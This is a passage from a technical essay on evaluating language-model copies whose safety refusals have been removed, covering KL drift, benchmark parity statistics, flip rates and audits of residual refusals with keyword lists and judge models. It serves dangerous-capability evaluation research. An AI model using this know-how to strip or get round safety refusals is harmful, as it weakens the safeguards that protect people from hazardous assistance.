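KL divergence on harmless prompts gives no direct information about drift on harmful ones. Measuring it on harmful prompts would not help much either, because the original model refuses them and a copy that complies must diverge sharply. The result would mix the intended change with any damage. Teacher forcing on the original's answers fails for the same reason, since those answers are refusals.

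Rare failures are also easy to miss because the usual figure is an average. If a copy matches its original perfectly on 99 prompts and diverges by 3 nats on the hundredth, the average is 0.03 nats, well below Young's limit. Reporting the largest values alongside the average would reveal this case, but not a failure that none of the test prompts trigger. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a fault, a random set of 350 prompts has about a 70% chance of containing no such prompt.

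The size of a divergence also doesn't show whether the change matters. Suppose the original begins 90% of its replies with "Sure" and 10% with "Certainly", and the copy does the reverse. The divergence is 1.76 nats, but the change is harmless. Suppose instead that the original gives a true answer a probability of 0.55 and a false one 0.45, and the copy swaps them. The divergence is only 0.02 nats, but under greedy decoding the copy gives the wrong answer.

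A LessWrong post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, reports evidence of this second kind of change. It compares originals and copies on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark where the popular answer to each question is false. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a ban on text written with a language model's help, so the results call for some extra caution, but the post describes its experiments in detail.

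The copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had a KL divergence of 0.034 from the original on ordinary prompts. When it had to choose between a true and a false answer, it preferred the true one 46.3% of the time, against 49.9% for the original. The difference was larger when the models wrote their own answers, with the original asserting something false on 18.6% of the questions and the copy on 30.6%. Answers changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on only 20. Much of the difference came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original replied that no composer is on record, while the copy confidently named one.

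False answers rose from 42.2% to 47.7% in a Llama copy but did not rise in a Gemma copy. The experimenters had named the Gemma copy in advance as the control because it had shown no change on the two-way choice. They edited each model only once, so the differences may reflect the particular copy as much as the model family. Two judge models had to agree before an answer counted as false. Agreement between the judge and human labels was only moderate, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison between each original model and its edited copy.

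The experimenters also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the Qwen model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 87.3% on the original and 86.7% on the copy. They conclude that the copy still knows the truth but is now more likely to state popular falsehoods. The claim that it still knows the truth is slightly too strong, because a classifier can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use when it answers. Still, the result makes it less likely that the edit erased the facts.

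The distinction may not help much on a test of hazardous knowledge. A copy that adds invented details to correct answers will lose marks on a written test even if its knowledge is intact, so its score will understate what the original model could do.

The post gives two explanations for why the KL check missed the change. The ordinary prompts did not include questions of this kind, and on many of the questions the competing answers had similar probabilities, so a small shift could flip the answer. The experimenters did not measure KL on the TruthfulQA questions, so the claim that it would have stayed small there too is untested. That claim seems more convincing for the two-way choice than for the written answers, where an invented name could produce a large divergence at the token where it appears.

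### What a low or a high value justifies

A low first-token KL shows that the copy begins its replies to prompts like those tested much as the original does. This is good evidence against a wrong template or a badly broken file, but it doesn't show that the copy has kept its abilities, since the ruined Gemma control also had a low value.

A low teacher-forced divergence is better evidence that a copy has kept its capabilities. Fourteen of Young's 42 main copies had values of 0.02 or less, and none lost as much as one point on the five-benchmark average. A copy of Gemma-4-31B with a slightly higher value, 0.026, lost 8.4 points on MBPP. The 0.02 figure was picked after seeing the results, so it suggests where losses might start but hasn't been tested as a threshold. It also applies only to Young's prompts and to greedy answers without written reasoning.

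A high value of either measure shows that something differs between the two runs, and the set-up is the first thing to check. When Young re-measured five saved copies of Gemma-2-27B, their first-token KL was between 0.40 and 0.49, far above the limit they had previously met. The saved configuration files lacked one setting, so the software used a different version of the attention calculation (the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens) for the copies than for the original. Restoring the setting, without changing the weights, lowered the values to between 0.07 and 0.11.

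If the set-up is sound, the evaluator can check which prompts and tokens contribute most to the divergence. Drift concentrated in greetings, formatting and harmless requests that the original model refused is probably a change of style or the intended effect. Drift in numbers, names and program code is more worrying. A high value is not enough to reject the copy, because four published copies drifted as far as a ruined one and kept their scores. But the evaluator can no longer assume the two models are alike, and has to show with benchmarks that the copy kept its abilities.

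## Testing for equal scores on ordinary benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks directly test whether a copy can still solve problems, because their questions rarely prompt either the copy or the original to refuse, and the answers can be checked against a key. The evaluator checks for parity, meaning scores that differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. A damaged copy can easily appear to have parity if the benchmark doesn't use the damaged skill or has too few questions to show the loss clearly.

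### Choosing benchmarks that use the same skills

The benchmarks should require the same skills as the hazardous test. A written biology test requires specialist knowledge and coherent reasoning over several paragraphs, so university-level biology and chemistry questions with written answers are a sensible substitute. A cybersecurity test may require code, long reasoning and tool use (sending commands to other software and acting on the results), so ordinary debugging tasks with the same tools are a closer match than any quiz. The five benchmarks Young used cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and short programs, but not tool use, so a copy could pass all five and still be worse than the original at a long session of commands.

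Long tasks need special attention because small errors compound. Suppose the original model gets each step of a problem right 99% of the time and the copy 98%. The copy scores only 1 point lower on one-step questions, but on a 50-step question where any error ruins the answer, the original succeeds 61% of the time and the copy 36%. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the gap on long tasks would usually be smaller than this, but a test of one-step questions would hardly show it.

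Multiple-choice scores also understate how much knowledge a model has lost. If a model no longer knows the answers to 10% of the questions on a four-option test, its score drops by only 7.5 points, because it still guesses a quarter of those answers correctly.

Equal scores show little if the original model scores close to the guessing rate, because the copy has little room to fall (a floor effect). They also show little if the original scores close to 100%, because the questions are probably so easy that even a damaged copy gets them right (a ceiling effect). Many current models are near the ceiling on older benchmarks such as GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. The questions most likely to reveal damage are those the original gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

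In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) study compressed models, which raise the same statistical problem as refusal-removed ones. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out removed nearly half the test but kept 86–89% of the questions on which two altered versions of the model later differed from the original. This saves computing time, but the shortened test omits questions that the original always got right, and failing one of those is a strong sign of damage. A margin chosen for the full test also has to be rescaled, because the same number of lost answers is a larger percentage of the shortened test.

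### How much the choice of benchmark matters

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether models recognise that someone has manipulated their earlier answers. They used refusal-removed copies of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and checked the copies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each model could write at most four tokens per answer, enough to name a letter but not to reason.

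The scores changed little. Five of the six scores moved by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The paper describes the scores as within 2.1% of the original, meaning 2.1 percentage points.

As a control, Nguyen and colleagues also tested random edits of the same form that did not target refusals. If these had lowered scores as much as the refusal edit did, the likely cause would have been something about editing or saving the files. The random edits changed scores by between −0.6 and +0.5 points, and Qwen3-32B scored 74.8% with one. So if the model's 2.1-point loss after the refusal edit is real, it probably comes from removing the refusals.

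These results are only partly reassuring, because one of the six copies had already failed a drift check. No version of the Gemma-3-12B copy met the study's limits on KL divergence, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the edit removed a substantial part of the model's harmless behaviour along with its refusals. Yet its MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. Either the damage did not affect exam knowledge, or picking a multiple-choice answer is too easy a task to reveal it.

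*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* gives a clearer example because it ran the same files through several tests. It made three copies of each of three models. The table shows the scores for one of the models, Yi-1.5-9B, on MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and GSM8K.

| Yi-1.5-9B | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| Copy A | 66.5 | 77.1 | 52.1 |
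| Copy B | 67.3 | 77.9 | 72.4 |
| Copy C | 68.0 | 78.5 | 70.5 |

Copy A lost 18.8 points on GSM8K but only about 1.5 on each of the other tests, so an evaluator who ran only MMLU and HellaSwag would have seen little damage. Copy B's gain of 1.5 points is the largest in the study, but it is probably noise, because the standard error of a GSM8K score was about 1.3 points. Of the eight copies besides Copy A, seven changed by 1.5 points or less on GSM8K and one lost 4.5.

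The 18.8-point drop may not all come from worse arithmetic. The study ran each test once and accepted only answers in a strict format, so a copy that solved a problem but presented the result differently would have scored zero on it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that this effect can be large. The same GSM8K answers from one model scored 23.2% under one rule for finding the final number and 56.6% under another. Scoring both models' answers under a strict and a lenient rule would show how much of a loss is due to formatting.

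The largest losses across several models come from tests of long reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They ran each original and its copy on three benchmarks:

- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems
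- GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test
- BBEH Mini, a short version of a test of varied and difficult reasoning

The copy did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original's score. For example, a 20% loss from a score of 50 is 10 points.

The individual figures are imprecise because the tests are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error bars are unreliable on tests this small. The direction of the results is more convincing. If removing refusals made no difference, each score would be about as likely to rise as fall, and ten or more losses out of twelve would happen about 2% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the twelve comparisons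 involve only four copies.

Some of the loss may come from reasoning that never finishes. On a set of harmful prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the share of reasoning cut off by the token limit rose after the edit in nearly every case. It stayed below 5% for most copies, but in one version of the gpt-oss copy the share rose from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some of the text looped or turned to gibberish. They ran the benchmarks on a different version, which failed to finish 4.1% of the time. Counting unfinished answers separately takes little work and lets the evaluator see whether a copy reasons badly or just runs out of tokens.

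Nguyen's and Yamaguchi's groups used different copies, so their results may differ partly because of the edits rather than the benchmarks. The Yi copy avoids this problem because the same file passed a knowledge test and failed a mathematics test. That is reason enough not to rely on MMLU when the hazardous test needs long answers.

### Comparing the answers question by question

Once both models have taken a benchmark, the natural step is to subtract one score from the other. This throws away useful information, because both models answered the same questions. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions with these results:

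| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 560 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 370 |

The original model scores 60% and the copy with refusals removed scores 59%. They got the same result on 930 questions, so only the other 70 provide evidence about which model is better. Of those, the original alone answered 40 correctly, and the copy alone answered 30 correctly.

McNemar's test uses only those 70 questions. If the models were equally able, each changed answer would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of 40 or more losses would be about 14%. Kübler and colleagues recommend this one-sided version for detecting a model that has become worse. To test for improvement as well, an evaluator would double the figure to 28%. Both figures are above the usual 5% limit, so the test finds no significant difference.

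The same counts give an interval for the size of the difference. Let *n* be the number of questions, *f* the share on which the result changed and *d* the difference in scores. The standard error is

SE = √((f − d²) / n)

Here f is 0.07 and d is −0.01, which gives 0.84 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 2.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in error from pairing free because it needs no extra runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a paired comparison sometimes detects differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

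The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and a copy that fails one may fail the whole group. On a reading test of this kind, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error of a single score. Treating each group as one unit when calculating the error corrects this, both for single scores and for differences between models.

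Models that reason at length often give a different answer on each attempt. An evaluator can run each question several times on both models, average each model's results for each question, and take the difference between the two averages. McNemar's test doesn't fit these averages, because a model can score partly right on a question, but the evaluator can easily calculate the standard error of the average difference from the differences on individual questions. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting just to make the answers more stable, because that changes the model's behaviour and can shift its score.

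### Reporting the answers that flipped

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) call an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a "flip". In the example, 7% of answers flipped although the score fell by only 1 point. Dutta and colleagues compared compressed models with their originals and found that accuracy usually stayed within 2 points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where the models had to write out several steps, 12–30% of answers flipped.

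A damaged model can gain nearly as many correct answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the model's top two choices. The preferred answer usually has a clear lead when the model is right and a smaller one when it is wrong, so a small disturbance rarely changes right answers but more often changes wrong ones, sometimes to the correct option. Fewer questions start out wrong, but their answers change more easily, so the gains and losses roughly cancel.

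Gains and losses can cancel completely, leaving the score unchanged. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those some answers had flipped between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17% went from wrong to right. Across the whole collection, the typical share of answers that flipped was about five times the typical change in score.

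Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation, so they propose flips as a warning sign in their own right. Kübler and colleagues object that flips happen even when nothing is wrong. When they ran an unchanged model twice, 1.3% of answers flipped, and moving it to different hardware or software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. Two altered versions of the model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first kept its accuracy while the second lost 0.8 points.

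Kübler and colleagues are right that flips alone do not show a loss. But flips still matter to an evaluator because the benchmark only stands in for the hazardous test. If 2% of answers flipped, the copy is hardly distinguishable from a rerun of the original, and its score on other questions should be close too. If 20% flipped and the gains happened to match the losses, they may not match on the hazardous test. Reporting losses and gains separately (40 lost and 30 gained) takes no extra work and lets readers judge this for themselves.

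It is also worth reading the flipped answers. If most of the 40 losses are long problems, or all come from one subject, the total understates the damage to that skill. The answers can also reveal faults outside the model, such as a marking rule that missed a correct answer. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The loss was much smaller in a spot check with different software, which suggested a bug in the program that had served the model.

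### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

McNemar's test found no significant difference between 40 losses and 30 gains, but this does not show that the models score equally. The test only measures whether there is enough evidence that they differ, and a small benchmark rarely provides enough even when they do. If the evaluator had used 200 questions and found 8 losses and 6 gains, the rates would be the same, but the two-sided probability would rise from 28% to 79%. The result would look more like parity despite resting on a fifth of the data.

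An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, say 3 points, and then tries to rule out two possibilities:

1. The copy is worse by 3 points or more.
2. The copy is better by 3 points or more.

The evaluator can claim parity within 3 points if the data reject, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the modified model scores at least 3 points lower than the original and the hypothesis that it scores at least 3 points higher. Statisticians call this procedure TOST, for "two one-sided tests". A shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

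For the 1,000-question benchmark, the interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors:

−1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.84 = −2.4 to +0.4

This interval lies between −3 and +3, so the copy passes. For the 200-question benchmark, the standard error is 1.87 points and the interval runs from −4.1 to +2.1. The copy fails because a loss of 4 points is consistent with the data. It would have failed even with 7 losses and 7 gains, because the interval would have run from −3.1 to +3.1. The normal approximation behind these intervals is also unreliable with so few flips, as Bowyer and colleagues warn, so a borderline pass on 200 questions would deserve little trust.

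A copy can also score significantly worse than the original and still pass. The altered model that lost 0.8 points in Kübler and colleagues' study had answered 25,282 questions, so the standard error was 0.19 points. If the two models were equally able, the chance of a loss that large would be about 2 in 100,000, so the loss is almost certainly real. But its 90% interval runs from −1.1 to −0.5 points, well inside a 3-point margin, and a loss of that size is too small to matter for most purposes.

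Five of the six copies that Nguyen and colleagues tested on MMLU would pass the equivalence test with a 3-point margin even if 14% of their answers had flipped, which is typical for compressed models on MMLU according to Singh. The sixth, a copy of Qwen3-32B, lost 2.1 points and would pass only if no more than about 3% of its answers had flipped. Kübler and colleagues saw nearly that many flips just from moving an unchanged model to different hardware, so this copy would probably fail.

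An evaluator who worries only about false reassurance can ignore the second possibility and require only that the lower end of the interval stay above −3. This shows that the copy is not much worse than the original. To learn what the original can do, the evaluator needs both limits.

Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because almost any difference can pass a margin chosen to fit it. They rarely do. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. The acceptable margin depends on the decision that the score will support.

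### How many questions parity takes

The number of questions depends on the margin and on how often answers flip. For an 80% chance of passing when the two models really are equal, the evaluator needs about

n = 8.56 × f / m²

questions, where *f* is the share of flips and *m* the margin. With 7% flips and a 3-point margin, that is 8.56 × 0.07 / 0.03², or about 670 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number. A small real loss also raises it, because it uses up part of the margin. If the copy is truly 1 point worse, the same test needs about 1,080 questions.

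Singh publishes tables of the sample sizes needed, but calculates them with 6.18 instead of 8.56. Using 6.18 would be right if a result could fail on only one side. When the models are equal, it can fail on either, so Singh's sample sizes give equal models about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%. The table below uses 8.56 with the typical flip rates Singh found for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical flips | Questions for a 3-point margin | Questions for a 2-point margin |
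|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 460 | 1,040 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 490 | 1,110 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 730 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 1,330 | 3,000 |

Several popular benchmarks are too small to establish parity within a narrow margin. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is far too small even for a 3-point margin. IFEval, an instruction-following test with 541 prompts, is just large enough for 3 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, enough for 3 points but not for 2. HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks, would need a flip rate below about 2% to have a good chance of establishing parity within 3 points. One AIME problem is worth more than the whole margin, so AIME can reveal a collapse but cannot establish parity. The best tests of long reasoning tend to be the smallest, so an evaluator may have to combine several of them or accept a wider margin for that skill. Running each question several times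 also helps, but it reduces only the noise from the model's own variation.

The flip rates in the table come from compressed models, and the rates for refusal-removed copies may be higher or lower. A trial run of a few hundred questions on the original model and its refusal-removed copy gives a better figure for planning.

Averaging results across benchmarks is risky because small changes on the others can hide a large loss on one, as nearly happened with the Yi copy. Kübler and colleagues describe a test that pools all the questions, which is better at finding a slight loss spread across every benchmark, and another that looks for the single worst benchmark, which is better at finding damage to one skill. Both test for differences, though. To show parity, it seems safest to require the copy to pass every relevant benchmark separately. This needs no statistical correction for multiple tests,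 because passing one by luck isn't enough. But it requires more questions, because a good copy can still fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent benchmarks, it will pass all five only about a third of the time.

### Whether parity carries over to hazardous subjects

Even strong results on harmless benchmarks may not carry over to hazardous questions, which are what the evaluator wants to know about. Whoever removed the refusals was trying to change how the model handles harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone, and often chose the version that changed harmless behaviour least. If the edit did damage, it may therefore show least on harmless questions.

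Young cites two results that give the objection empirical support. In one, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The model may never have had the skill, or the edit may have removed some of it. Equal scores on harmless benchmarks before and after the edit would not show which explanation is correct.

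In the other result, experimenters took models trained to refuse harmless topics and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) to make them answer. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. Because the topics were harmless, the experimenters could compare the answers with what the model could do before it learned to refuse, which is impossible with a real hazardous test. The 92% figure does not apply to refusal-removed copies, because a jailbreak adds distracting text to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a refusal-removed copy is an altered model that receives the ordinary question.

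An evaluator could still borrow the design. They would measure the original model's score on a harmless subject, train a version to refuse that subject, remove the refusals in the same way as for the real copy, and see whether the old score returns. If it doesn't, the removal is losing ability that the model had. A recovered score is weaker evidence that the real copy kept its ability, because refusals added for an experiment may be easier to remove cleanly than those from a developer's full safety training.

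The objection is also stronger for some abilities than for others. Long reasoning, programming and tool use serve both harmless and hazardous tasks, so an edit seems unlikely to impair a model's debugging only when the program is malicious. But a model could plausibly lose specialised knowledge, such as facts about dangerous pathogens, or state it less reliably, while keeping its general knowledge of biology.

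To compare the models' knowledge, the evaluator can ask questions that move closer to the hazardous subject in stages, starting with general biology, then microbiology, then the mildest questions about pathogens that the original will still answer. If the difference between the models' scores stays the same at every stage, the evaluator can reasonably expect a similar difference on the hazardous test. If the copy scores half a point lower than the original on general biology, 1 point lower on microbiology and 4 points lower on pathogens, its hazardous score is probably too low, even if the average over all the questions passes. The questions at each stage should require written answers if the hazardous test does, because a copy can match its original on multiple choice and still write worse answers, as one of Dombrowski and colleagues' Llama copies did.

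## Counting the refusals that remain

A copy can pass the drift and benchmark checks, which use harmless material, and still refuse most harmful requests, because a copy that has barely changed passes both easily. All 42 of Young's main copies met the same limit on first-token KL, but they refused between 0.6% and 90.1% of 972 harmful prompts. The copy at 90.1% refused slightly more than its original (89.3%) and lost only about 1 point on average across the five benchmarks.

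A refusal audit measures residual refusal, the *r* in the formula for the copy's score. The evaluator collects harmful prompts, generates a reply to each, labels the replies, has people check some of the labels, and reports the refusal rate with an interval.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts have to be held out, because a copy chosen for refusing least on a fixed set of prompts will look better on that set than it is. Suppose its maker tries 100 versions, each with a true refusal rate of 10% on harmful prompts. On 100 prompts, the counts will scatter around 10 by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 3. The maker keeps that version and reports 3%, although it is no better than the rest. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to refuse the same prompts.

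When Young re-scored the 46 saved files on the 100 prompts used to select them, 27 produced more refusals than before and 10 produced fewer. One would expect a small rise like this after picking the lowest of many refusal counts, though saving the files may have contributed.

Young therefore graded the copies on 972 prompts from other sources: four public collections (JailbreakBench, XSTest, StrongREJECT and HarmBench) and a bank of malicious-code requests that Young had helped to compile. Young fixed the list before generating any replies, then flagged 44 prompts that matched the data used to make the copies and reported results with and without them. The matching compared wording, so it would have missed paraphrases.

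The same copy could have very different refusal rates on the two sets of prompts. One Qwen copy refused 89 of the 100 selection prompts but 47.4% of the held-out ones. A copy of a newer Qwen model refused 47 of the selection prompts and 74.3% of the held-out ones. Part of the difference comes from the labelling, since a keyword list identified refusals on the selection prompts and a judge model identified them on the held-out ones. Still, an evaluator with only the selection counts would have ranked the two copies in the wrong order.

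Refusals also depend on the subject of the request, so the prompts should come from several sources. Young tested whether newer models keep more of their refusals than older ones, and the result for the two Gemma models reversed depending on the source of the prompts. In one comparison, averaged over three copies of each, the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal on the malicious-code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public collections. Of the 32 copies of larger models, 15 refused none of the 200 malicious-code prompts, but all 15 refused at least one prompt in the other collections. An audit before a biology test should include plenty of biology requests, about as harsh as those on the test.

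### What a count of zero allows

A copy that refuses nothing in the audit may still refuse occasionally. If it refuses a share *r* of prompts like these, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, its true refusal rate could still be about 3%, and if it refuses none of 300, the rate could be about 1%. A single refusal raises this upper limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts, so a model that refuses one prompt in 100 could have a true rate of nearly 5%.

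A copy that refuses none of 100 test prompts could still have a true refusal rate of 3%. If it could answer 60 of 100 hazardous questions correctly without refusals, that rate would lower its score by 1.8 points, more than half of a 3-point equivalence margin.

The evaluator needs a confidence interval that works for small counts of refusals. The usual interval, plus or minus two standard errors, has zero width when the count is zero. Young uses Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. The copy with the fewest refusals refused 6 of the 972 prompts, and its Wilson interval is 0.3% to 1.3%.

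These intervals cover only the chance variation from which prompts the evaluator used, not differences between copies, which can be much larger. Young remade ten copies with a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), and the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Three of the second runs also processed fewer prompts at once, so the seed may not explain all of the change, but excluding them lowers the estimated standard deviation between runs only from 9.2 to 7.2 points.

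Because of this variation, an evaluator can't use a refusal rate measured on another copy, even one made from the same original with the same software and settings. The variation doesn't matter if the evaluator audits the exact file they will run on the hazardous test.

### How detectors compare with people

The simplest refusal detector is a keyword list, which flags any reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot". Small classifiers learn from labelled examples, and larger language models can judge the request and the reply together. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends tailoring a keyword list to the application and warns that ready-made classifiers may miss an application's style of refusing. It describes general language models as more flexible and better at using context.

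Researchers usually report how well a detector agrees with human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a detector and a person each label 90% of replies as compliant. They would agree on 82% of replies even if both labelled at random at that rate. If they agree on 91%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.5. This correction matters for refusal-removed copies because a detector that never reported a refusal would still agree with people on most replies.

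Young cites an older comparison from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark that Xie, Qi and colleagues published in 2025. Agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard (an open judge model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content), and about 0.81 for language models tuned for the task.

Several newer studies have repeated this check. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which measures biosecurity risks, used 200 replies from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) checked a language-model judge on 100 replies, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) checked a panel of three judges on 50.

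| Source of the human labels | Keyword list (kappa) | Judge model (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 0.37 | 0.61 (WildGuard), about 0.81 (tuned judges) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | 0.80 (SORRY-Bench's tuned judge) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 (WildGuard) |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | not reported | 0.86 |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | not reported | 0.80 (panel of three) |

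Judges detected refusals better than keyword lists in every study that tested both. Scores are harder to compare across studies because the keyword lists and the replies differed. The high scores in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also cover only the replies on which the human annotators agreed, which excludes the difficult ones. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the tuned judge's kappa of 0.80 nearly equalled the 0.81 between the two human annotators, so there was little room for improvement.

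Agreement also depends on how detailed the labels are. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge sorted replies into helping, deflecting and refusing outright, and its kappa with two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93. For two further labels, engagement and harm, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.59. This is a reason to keep the refusal count simple and assess partial compliance separately.

Judges seem to err by reporting too many refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found eight judging errors in 89 replies, and seven of them were compliant replies labelled as refusals. All five judging errors reported in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* were also of this kind. An evaluator who rejects copies with too many refusals will therefore sometimes reject a good one, which is a fairly safe mistake. But an evaluator who divides the copy's score by 1 − r to correct for refusals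 will overestimate what the original model can do.

### How the detectors do on refusal-removed copies

Young compared a list of 33 keywords with WildGuard on the same replies. When the keyword search covered only the first 100 tokens, as in the software that had selected the copies, the keyword refusal rate averaged only 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's across the 42 copies, with an interval from −1.0 to +1.9. For individual copies, however, the two rates differed by 7 points on average. Keywords gave a significantly higher rate for 14 copies and a significantly lower one for 11. An evaluator usually has just one copy, so close agreement on the average across 42 offers little reassurance.

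The result also depended on how much of the reply the keyword search covered. When it covered the full reply, the keyword refusal rate was 8.4 points above the judge's. The list includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which often appear in warnings late in a long answer. About 91% of the replies that only the keyword list flagged contained such words but no phrase in which the model declined or called itself an AI.

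The keyword list and the judge model, WildGuard, disagreed on 8% of the original models' replies and 28% of the replies from copies with their refusals removed. Their kappa fell from 0.73 to about 0.40. WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on the originals and 0.82 on the copies. So the good record of keyword lists on ordinary models doesn't carry over to models whose refusals have been removed. For eight copies by other publishers, the keyword list put the combined refusal rate at 22.9%, while WildGuard put it at 6.4%.

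The judge is probably more accurate, but Young did no human labelling and says that neither detector can be called correct where they disagree. Nobody had compared WildGuard's labels with human labels on replies from refusal-removed copies. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The OLMo models raise a more specific worry because they come from the same developer as WildGuard, and their training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train it. The judge and the models it labels may therefore have some of the same biases. Qwen3Guard gave similar results for OLMo, which makes a large bias less likely. An evaluator can avoid this worry by using at least one judge from a developer unconnected with the model.

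### Checking the labels by hand

Human labels let the evaluator correct the rate as well as check the detector. Let *c* be the share of true refusals that the detector catches and *f* the share of compliant replies that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

reported rate = r × c + (1 − r) × f

The keyword list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and wrongly flagged about 4 of 106 compliant replies. With those error rates, it would report a refusal rate of about 4% for a copy that never refuses and 30% for one that refuses half the time. The missed refusals and false flags cancel out only when the true rate is about 8%. False flags matter most for copies that rarely refuse, because nearly all their replies are compliant.

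For each pair of models in a comparison, Young proposes that people label 100 replies on which the detectors disagree and 50 on which they agree. If a detector is wrong on about 10% of the disputed replies, a sample of 100 measures that error rate to within about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.059). The 50 agreed replies are meant to catch mistakes that the detectors share.

The sample of 50 seems too small for an evaluator who needs a very low refusal rate. Even if people find no errors in it, up to 5.8% of the agreed labels could be wrong. Suppose the detectors agree that 860 of 1,000 replies comply. Even if all 50 sampled replies came from those 860, up to about 50 refusals could remain hidden among them, which is 5% of all replies. Reading 300 of the 860 without finding a refusal would lower that limit to about 9 hidden refusals.

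The results from each group then have to be weighted by its size. Here is an example with invented numbers for 1,000 replies.

| What the two detectors reported | Replies | Share that people call refusals | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refusal | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| One refusal, one compliance | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Both compliance | 860 | 0% | 0 |
| All replies | 1,000 | | 68 |

The estimate is 6.8%. A simple average of the replies that people read would differ, because disputed replies make up a much larger share of that sample than of the full set.

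Annotators shouldn't know what the detectors reported. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the annotator saw the request and the reply in shuffled order, without the model's name or the judge's verdict, and labelled each reply as complied, partial, refused or unsure. The sample favoured replies that a judge was likely to get wrong, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual keywords. But one author labelled all 100 replies, so the study can't show how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

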